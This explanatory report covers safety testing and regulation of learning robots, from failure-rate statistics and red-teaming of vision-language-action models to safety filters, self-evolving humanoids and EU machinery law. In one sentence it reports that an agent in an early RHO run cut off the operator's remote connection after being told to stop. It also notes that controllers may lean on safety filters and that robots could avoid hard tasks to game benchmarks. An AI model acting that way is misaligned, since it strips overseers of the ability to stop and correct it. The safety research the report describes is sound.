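If a robot succeeds in 63 of 70 trials (90%), the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 80.5% to 95.9%, according to NVIDIA's introduction to its simulated benchmark RoboLab. A robot with a true success rate of 80.5% would succeed 63 or more times in only 2.5% of such 70-trial tests, and one with a true rate of 95.9% would succeed 63 or fewer times equally rarely. With the same 90% success over 1,030 trials, the interval narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%.

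Safety tests usually look for failures that should almost never happen. If each trial has a probability p of a dangerous failure, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or three weeks of continuous testing at one minute per trial. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Even 1 in 10,000 may be too high, since a thousand robots each doing 100 tasks a day would average ten failures a day.

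The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the controller stays the same, and that the team didn't use these trials to choose it. If 1,000 controllers each fail 1% of the time, about 49 of them will pass all 300 trials by luck, so the team has to test the chosen one again.

Simulation makes it easy to run 30,000 trials. It also lets a team repeat a failure exactly and stage situations that would be dangerous with a real robot. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a robot told to put all the plastic bottles in a bin did so but also threw away an orange. A simple success score would not record that mistake, so RoboLab logs events such as grasping the wrong object, dropping something or hitting something with the gripper.

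Simulated trials can bound only the failure rate in simulation, which may differ from the rate on the real robot because of the reality gap. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses, which the team can then check with its limited number of real trials.

### Evolving situations that make a robot fail

Random tests mostly repeat easy situations. Quality-diversity search can collect a variety of hard ones by evolving the test situations and assigning higher fitness to those in which the robot fails.

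In 2021, Matthew Fontaine and Stefanos Nikolaidis used MAP-Elites to test software that helps a person steer a robot arm by guessing which object the person wants. The search varied the positions of the objects and the person's movements. It explored the possible situations better than random simulation or ordinary optimisation. Some of the failures it found confirmed earlier theory, while others surprised the researchers.

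Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, applied the idea to VLAs. Their method, Q-DEG, works like this:

1. CMA-ES proposes eight scenes by changing 25 numbers, such as the positions of the objects, camera and light.
2. An optimiser corrects scenes that no longer match the instruction. If the robot has to pick up a bowl next to a plate, it moves the bowl and plate close together again.
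3. The VLA attempts the task four times in each scene, and the share of failures becomes the scene's score.
4. The search compresses the VLA's internal activity at the start of the attempts to two numbers and uses them to place the scene in a grid of 10,000 cells.
5. CMA-ES receives the score minus the cell's threshold, which starts at zero and rises by a tenth of the difference whenever a scene exceeds it.

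For example, if the first scene in a cell has a failure rate of 75%, it scores 0.75 and raises the threshold to 0.075. The next scene in that cell with the same failure rate scores only 0.675. This gradually pushes the search towards kinds of scenes it has explored less.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned each VLA on its own successful attempts in these scenes. In simulations with three VLAs, this made them more robust in unfamiliar hard scenes than fine-tuning on scenes from random sampling or from CMA-ES without the diversity requirement. They report that it also helped with transfer to a real robot.

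Q-DEG scores a scene zero when all four attempts fail, because there is no successful attempt to learn from. A safety tester would want to keep those scenes. The method also counts every unfinished task as the same kind of failure, whether the gripper missed the bowl or hit a person. The search would have to score something like contact force or distance to a person to look for danger.

Four attempts per scene are also too few to find rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 100 attempts would appear in only about 4% of the scenes where it is possible. Because the search looks for hard scenes, the failure rate it finds can't be used to estimate how often the robot would fail in ordinary use.

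### Penalties and limits during training

The simplest safeguard in training is a penalty in the reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, used RL to train a Unitree Go2 to walk and jump over obstacles. Their reward subtracts 10 points at any step when a joint uses more than 300 watts. The robot earns up to 3.5 points a step for following the commanded movement and staying upright. So if exceeding the limit for one step prevents a fall, the robot can earn back the lost points in three more steps, or 0.06 seconds.

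The same simulation also limits each joint's torque to 30 newton-metres. The controller can command more, but the simulated motor won't produce it, so the controller can't exceed the limit to earn more reward.

Constrained RL separates the safety requirement from the reward:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here C is the expected total of some quantity to be limited, such as the number of hard contacts per episode, and d is the most the designer allows. A common method maximises J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), raising λ when C(π) is above d and lowering it when C(π) is below d. The designer then chooses an acceptable number of contacts, which is easier than guessing the right penalty.

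The limit usually applies to an average. Suppose d is 0.01 hard contacts per episode and the robot meets a narrow doorway in one episode out of 100. A controller that hits the frame every time would still stay within the limit. In a building with more narrow doorways, the same controller would exceed it.

### Filtering unsafe actions

A safety filter checks every action while the robot is working and changes those that would be unsafe. Take a wheeled robot moving towards a stationary person at speed v, with a distance D between them. If it can brake at a rate of a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The safety margin is what remains:

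h = D − v²/(2a)

The robot can still stop in time as long as h is at least zero. A control-barrier condition also limits how quickly the margin may shrink, by requiring dh/dt ≥ −γh. The closer the robot is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach it. If u is the robot's acceleration towards the person, then dh/dt = −v − vu/a, and the condition becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

The table shows the result for a robot moving at 1 metre per second with a = 2 metres per second squared and γ = 1 per second.

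| Distance (m) | Safety margin h (m) | Highest allowed acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −2.0 |

If the learned controller outputs an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 0.75 metres, the filter changes this to −1, which makes the robot brake. If the controller is already braking harder than that, the filter does nothing.

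The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the formula are accurate. Wang and colleagues found that using the Go2's stated maximum torque of 45 newton-metres made their simulation unrealistic during aggressive movements, while 30 worked much better. If a wheeled robot's real braking were also a third weaker than its filter assumed, the robot in the last row would hit the person at about 0.6 metres per second. The filter could also fail if a sensor missed the person or the person walked towards the robot.

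Extra sensors can help a robot detect people. Mint describes Fort Robotics software that combines information from several sensors, which can include some mounted around the workspace. But a legged robot is harder to stop safely, even when it detects everyone. How hard it can brake depends on which feet are on the ground, and a sudden stop can make it fall.

### Falling back to a simpler way of walking

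A robot can also switch to simpler behaviour when conditions become unfamiliar. The Go2 in Wang and colleagues' experiments uses a depth camera to see the ground ahead. If the image becomes unreliable, the controller stops using it and guides the robot's walking using only measurements of its body and joints.

In simulation, a teacher network first learned to walk with an accurate map of the ground, which the researchers hid in 40% of episodes on ordinary terrain. A student network then learned to imitate the teacher using camera images, some of which the researchers corrupted. The student includes a gate that estimates the image's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate blocks the camera input when this score falls below 0.5 and restores it only when the score reaches 0.8, which prevents rapid switching.

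On the real robot, the team tested six kinds of interference, such as covering the camera, shining a flashlight into it or blurring the image. The robot completed 173 of 180 trials, but 60 of the trials only required it to stay in place, which inflates the overall success rate. All seven failures occurred in the 60 trials that required it to move on stairs, and it failed five of the ten such trials with motion blur. It completed all 30 trials with the camera covered, but by the 3/n rule its true failure rate in that condition could still be about 10%.

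The hardware test did not include a robot without the fallback. In simulation with severe interference, the full method climbed stairs in 95% of trials. A version without the gate or the uncertainty estimate succeeded in 73%, and a version whose teacher had never practised without the map succeeded in none. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising without vision, though detecting bad images added 22 percentage points.

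The gate is less reliable with unfamiliar interference. It missed 3% of corrupted steps when the pattern resembled those used in training, but 24% when the patterns were new arrangements of stripes and ellipses. Some tasks have no safe fallback. A robot can often climb stairs without seeing them, but it can't plan a jump across a gap it can't see. If the robot uses the same camera to avoid people, shutting out the image could keep it upright but make it more likely to walk into someone.

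### Choosing safe trials on a real robot

When a robot has to learn on hardware, the search itself can choose dangerous trials. Safe Bayesian optimisation reduces this risk by predicting a safety measure for each setting and trying only those that satisfy

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ s

Here μ is the predicted safety, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, s is the lowest acceptable value, and β sets how cautious the search is. Suppose s = 0.5 and β = 2. A familiar gait with a predicted stability of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.1 has a cautious estimate, μ − βσ, of 0.55, so the robot can try it. An unfamiliar gait with a higher prediction of 0.9 but an uncertainty of 0.3 has an estimate of only 0.3, so the robot cannot try it yet. If trials of similar gaits reduce that uncertainty to 0.15 without changing the prediction, the estimate rises to 0.6 and the robot can try the gait.

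Searching safely for new gaits requires at least one safe gait to start from, a way to measure safety, and a model that correctly represents how similar two gaits are, even after the robot is damaged.

Kim used a related rule for the simulated hexapod with leg damage. The search gave priority to gaits with a cautious survival estimate of at least 0.7. If no untried gait reached this level, it tried the one with the highest estimate. On a real robot, stopping and waiting for help would be safer.

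### Limits built into the machine

Force and speed limits in the motors, like the force limit on ENPIRE's grippers, work no matter what the controller commands. Mint reports that Cobot's wheeled robots move at walking pace and can't grip hard enough to crush things. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also identifies a trend in physical safety research toward compliance mechanisms, which let parts of the robot yield on contact.

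These limits also restrict what the robot can do. A humanoid needs strong, fast leg movements to recover from a stumble, so limits that make a kick less dangerous could make a fall more likely. They don't reduce the force of the fall itself, which comes mostly from the robot's weight. A robot that stays within these limits can still cause harm if it is holding a knife or a pan of boiling water.

### Replacing the controller with a newly evolved one

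Limits in the motors still work with a new controller, as long as the search can't change them. Co-design can change them because it may make a limb longer or heavier. Software limits also need protection from coding agents. ENPIRE's agents couldn't edit the code that kept the robot in its safe area, but in an early RHO run, an agent cut off the operator's remote connection after being told to stop.

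A separate safety filter can also stay in place, because it uses the robot's position, speed and braking ability instead of the controller's weights. But evolved controllers could come to depend on it. If the filter is active during the search and its interventions don't reduce fitness, the best-scoring controller may always drive at full speed and rely on the filter to brake. Any error in the filter would then matter much more. A team could guard against this by subtracting fitness for each intervention and by testing the controller in simulation with the filter off.

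PROOF's gate and fallback are part of the trained network, so replacing that network replaces them too. A separate fallback controller would remain, but the new main controller might make the robot run faster or lean further than the old one did. The team would have to check that the fallback can take over at those speeds and angles.

Penalties and constraints affect only the controller trained with them. Training a new controller with the same ones may make it safe too, but it still needs its own tests. The predictions used to choose safe trials may also be wrong if the new controller responds differently to the same settings.

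Scenes that made the old controller fail are still useful as a quick first test of its replacement, but the team also needs to search for the new controller's own weaknesses. The count of trials without a failure restarts from zero, so a single robot that received a new controller every week could never finish the three weeks of testing needed to bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. Ten identical robots could finish in about two days if people or machines could reset the scene quickly enough.

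## Robots that change after deployment, and the rules that apply to them

Suppose a manufacturer runs 30,000 trials of one controller without a failure, sells 1,000 robots with it and lets each robot learn in its owner's home. A month later the robots have 1,000 different controllers, none of which was tested in those trials. Pooling the robots' records doesn't make up for the missing tests, because one controller's record is only weak evidence of how another will behave.

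Forbidding all changes isn't safe either, because the manufacturer has to be able to correct faults, and a controller that can't change suits the robot less well as its joints wear. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of humanoid robots that keep improving after deployment, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) add that homes, tasks and users also change over the years.

### Five parts that can change

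Nguyen and colleagues describe a deployed robot as a state with five parts, s = (π, Φ, M, W, B):

| Part | What it contains | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, π | The controller | A faster way of lifting |
| Perception, Φ | The networks that interpret sensor data | Better recognition of glass |
| Memory, M | Stored skills, past experience and learned models of the world | A new skill in the library |
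| Workflow, W | The way the robot plans and divides up tasks | Clearing the table before washing up |
| Body, B | The software's record of the limbs, sensors and motors | New settings after a gripper replacement |

The robot senses and acts in a fast inner loop, while all five parts stay fixed. A slow outer loop, which takes hours to months, uses the robot's experience to propose a new state. For example, ASPIRE's coding agent adds skills to a library, which changes the memory without changing any network's weights.

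The outer loop tries to maximise

V = E[ Σ γ^τ (U − aD − bR) ], with s always inside a safe region

Here τ counts the updates and γ is the discount factor. U is the useful work the robot does between updates, D is the penalty for changing faster than anyone can check, and R is the penalty for losing old abilities. The penalties are weighted by a and b. The safe region is a hard limit, so no amount of useful work can make up for leaving it.

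### A faster way to lift a pan

A home robot might move a pan of hot oil 40 centimetres sideways from the stove to the counter. Its developers tested a two-handed movement that takes two seconds, but the robot then learns to do it with one hand in one second.

If the robot speeds up steadily for half the distance and slows down for the other half, its top speed rises from 0.4 to 0.8 metres per second and its acceleration from 0.4 to 1.6 metres per second squared. The acceleration tilts the surface of the oil. Even without sloshing, the oil in a pan 28 centimetres wide would rise at the edge by about 0.6 centimetres with the old movement and 2.3 with the new one, so a pan filled to 2 centimetres below the rim would now spill.

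Someone would therefore have to recheck:

- whether one hand can hold the heaviest pan, even with greasy or worn fingertips;
- whether the robot keeps its balance with the weight on one side;
- the braking distance, which quadruples when the speed doubles;
- the force of a collision, which doubles;
- whether the oil stays in the pan during an emergency stop;
- whether the camera still detects a child in time;
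- other tasks that use the same skill, such as pouring;
- whether the robot can still do the two-handed lift.

Nguyen and colleagues organise the safeguards for such an update into five layers:

1. A trust region limits the size of a single change. Halving the time in one step would probably be too much, so the robot would have to speed up gradually.
2. A verification gate tests the update in a simulator or a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen, before the real robot uses it.
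3. A monotonicity check rejects the update if any protected safety skill gets worse, such as stopping when a hand is in the way.
4. An alignment check compares the robot's new aims with what people want. The owner may prefer hot oil to move slowly.
5. A human envelope surrounds the whole process. People can pause the learning, restore an earlier version, and lock parts such as a tested walking controller.

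Fifty small updates that each make the movement 2% faster would together make it 2.7 times as fast, so the checks need to compare each new version with the one people originally tested as well as the previous one. The verification gate also depends on how accurately its simulator models the task. If the simulator treats the pan and oil as one solid object, it won't simulate the oil spilling, and the faster movement will pass.

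The evidence for these layers comes largely from experiments that did not test a long series of updates on one robot. In one experiment the survey cites, a Unitree G1 humanoid used learned control and a simpler planner that people can inspect to cross a beam 20 centimetres wide twenty times without failing. Twenty successful trials are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%, and they provide little evidence of how the robot would perform after repeated updates.

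For the human envelope, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a version of ShieldAgent for humanoids could check proposed updates. ShieldAgent checks another AI agent's actions against written safety rules. Its recall was 90.1%, so it missed about one violation in ten.

If every check fails, a system called SafeFall can limit the damage to the robot, but it doesn't stop the robot from landing on someone. SafeFall predicts when a fall is unavoidable and switches to a controller that spreads the impact and protects the robot's vulnerable parts.

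### Measuring a robot that keeps changing

A single test can't measure how well a robot copes with change, so Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures. Suppose the pan robot gets a new gripper and its success rate falls from 0.90 to 0.60. Three updates raise the rate to 0.70, 0.80 and then 0.88. The team counts 95% of the old rate as recovery.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
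| Adaptation rate | 1 divided by the number of updates until recovery | 1/3 |
| Transient cost | Total shortfall in performance until recovery | 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.62 |
| Forgetting rate | Average drop from the best past level, over all old skills | 0.02 if the robot completely loses one of 50 perfect skills |
| Safety-regression rate | Share of update steps at which the robot is outside the admissible region | 0.02 if this happens at one step in 50 |

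Even a forgetting rate as low as 0.02 could mean that the robot no longer stops for a child, so the monotonicity check has to protect each safety skill individually. The safety-regression rate similarly ignores severity, since it counts a slight excess of speed and a serious burn equally. It also misses hazards left out of the definition of the admissible region, such as spilled oil.

Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid that enforces monotonicity. Enforcing it would take thousands of trials for each protected skill to show that a rare failure hasn't become more common.

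They also find that existing safeguards mostly don't account for changes to the robot's body. An earlier study of self-improving software agents identified the model, memory, tools and workflows as sources of risk, but didn't cover the body because software agents don't have one. In a robot, an outdated record of the body can undermine the other checks, because the simulator would test each update on the old body. Nguyen and colleagues suggest allowing only small corrections after a hardware change, until the robot has gathered enough experience with the new part. Refitting the simulator to the changed robot, as PACE does, would also help.

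According to the survey, the most important gap is the lack of a benchmark for self-evolving humanoids. A fixed test can be misleading if the robot helps choose its own tasks, because the robot may do well by avoiding situations in which it would fail.

### Robots that produce other robots

Some researchers have considered a more radical change, in which physical robots reproduce and pass on their designs. In *Robot Evolution* (2021), Eiben, Ellers and colleagues argue that the randomness and complexity of evolution would severely weaken human control. They discuss the risks that robots could multiply out of control, evolve harmful traits, or come to dominate people.

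In an ordinary evolutionary search, people choose the fitness measure. If robots could build copies of themselves wherever they worked, the designs that produced the most copies would spread, whether or not they were useful. A robot that took parts from other machines might leave more descendants than one that did its job. It would also be harder to assign responsibility for an injury, since nobody would have designed the robot that caused it.

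The proposed safeguard is central control over production. Robots could supply designs, but only a facility under human control could build new robots, so people could inspect each design and stop production. The facility's capacity would also limit population growth. A population that doubled every month would grow from one robot to 4,096 in a year, while a facility that built ten a month would add 120.

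This danger is still remote. Eiben and colleagues note that earlier self-reproducing machines made identical copies, so selection had no variation to act on. Nitschke and Eiben wrote that, as of 2022, real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project came closer, but it still depended on ready-made parts. Any robot that needs factory-made motors, batteries and computer chips is already under a form of central control.

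Software is easier to copy than hardware. If a company selects the best controller from its fleet and installs it on every robot, a harmful trait can spread to thousands of machines overnight without anyone building a new robot. Controlling factories wouldn't prevent that, but testing each update on a few robots first would slow it down.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It has special rules for "self-evolving behaviour", and the strictest apply to machine learning that ensures a safety function. An independent body, rather than the manufacturer alone, must assess such systems (European Parliament, *Regulation on machinery products*). If the system is built into a larger machine, only the system needs this assessment.

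A safety function is one that serves to eliminate or reduce a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A network that stops a robot when it detects a person clearly performs a safety function, but one that decides how to lift a pan may not, even though a mistake could burn someone.

The law doesn't define "self-evolving", and people disagree about whether the term includes networks that stop learning before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that most deployed systems are of this kind. It argues that a system's treatment under the law depends on its capabilities rather than on when it learned them. It concludes that, on this reading, most machine-learning components will probably have to meet the stricter requirements.

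The European Commission is preparing a guide that could help, though it won't be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, the expert group had approved four chapters of the Commission's guide, but the editors had not agreed on the one about AI safety functions. Industry associations asked that independent assessment not become compulsory until at least 24 months after the guide settles the matter. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay, and a July 2026 amendment to the law did not include it.

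Whatever the term turns out to cover, the European Union's regulation sets several requirements for machines that evolve:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards that are foreseeable from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.
- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.
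- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems have to record data on their safety decisions, and these must remain available for a year. A log of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years.

These rules partly match the human envelope and would help investigators find out what changed. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose robot. If the manufacturer defines the task as "kitchen work", the limit excludes very little, but if the task is "move this pan to this counter", the robot can't learn much.

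Replacing the controller may require a new assessment if the change counts as a "substantial modification". A change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and must reassess the machine. Private owners who modify their own machines are exempt.

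A planned update is therefore not a substantial modification, even if it makes the robot more dangerous. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) states in its preamble that the original risk assessment should cover software updates foreseen at the time of sale. An assessor in 2027 can't examine the movements of a controller that a search will produce in 2029, but can set limits that every later controller must stay within, such as a top speed while carrying liquids.

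### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, originally placed its own requirements on high-risk AI in machinery. This changed with the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026). Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

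The new requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Machinery Regulation will apply without these requirements for about 18 months before they are due.

The AI Act also has a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. A change that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment doesn't require a new assessment, but other substantial modifications do. The Commission doesn't have to carry this rule over, so the machinery regulation's own definition of a substantial modification will matter most for machinery.

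The amendment also redefined the term "safety component". AI used only for convenience or better performance doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A humanoid's balance controller seems to qualify, since the robot could fall on someone if the controller failed. But to be high-risk, the AI must also belong to a product that legally requires an independent assessment. If the Machinery Regulation doesn't require one for a robot with a learned balance controller, the high-risk rules may not apply to the controller either.

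### Standards for industrial and balancing robots

Laws set general requirements, and standards give engineers detailed ways to meet them. Standards are usually voluntary, but if the EU has officially listed one, a machine that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

ISO 10218:2025 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other its use in a workplace. It specifies safety functions, such as emergency stops and speed limits, and how reliable they must be. If these functions are separate from the learned controller, a company can replace the controller without altering them, but it still has to check whether the new movements create hazards in the workplace. Nguyen and colleagues point out that robot-safety standards assume fixed behaviour and offer no clear way to recertify a machine that keeps changing.

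The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to end the danger without creating additional risks, but a balancing robot such as a humanoid may fall if the stop cuts its power. If the robot has to keep balancing while it stops, its balance controller becomes part of the emergency stop, and replacing the controller means testing the stop again. Since 2025, an ISO working group has been drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, but a draft doesn't yet require anyone to repeat the test.

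### Gaps between the rules

The pan-carrying robot might fall under different laws in a restaurant and in a home. In a restaurant, it would probably count as machinery. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment laws, and it is unclear whether a home humanoid is such an appliance. If it is, the rules on self-evolving machinery won't apply. The AI Act's high-risk rules might not apply either, since needing an independent assessment only for its radio equipment doesn't make a robot high-risk. General product-safety law would still apply, but it has no detailed procedure for approving what a robot learns.

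The rules also leave a gap for changes that the robot makes by itself. Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the duties that follow from it. If a robot learns something its manufacturer didn't foresee, neither the owner nor the manufacturer has clearly carried out a modification. A new movement also doesn't count as a substantial modification if it increases a risk without requiring new guards or extra stability.

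None of these rules requires the developer to retest a protected set of skills after every learned change. The law forbids hazardous changes, but a manufacturer could comply in many ways, and without an agreed test it is hard to tell whether a particular check is good enough.

Nguyen and colleagues add that it is unclear who is responsible when a self-taught behaviour injures someone. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, partly answers this. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it has to consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. This could help an injured person get compensation from the manufacturer, but the directive doesn't require anyone to test a newly learned behaviour before the robot uses it.
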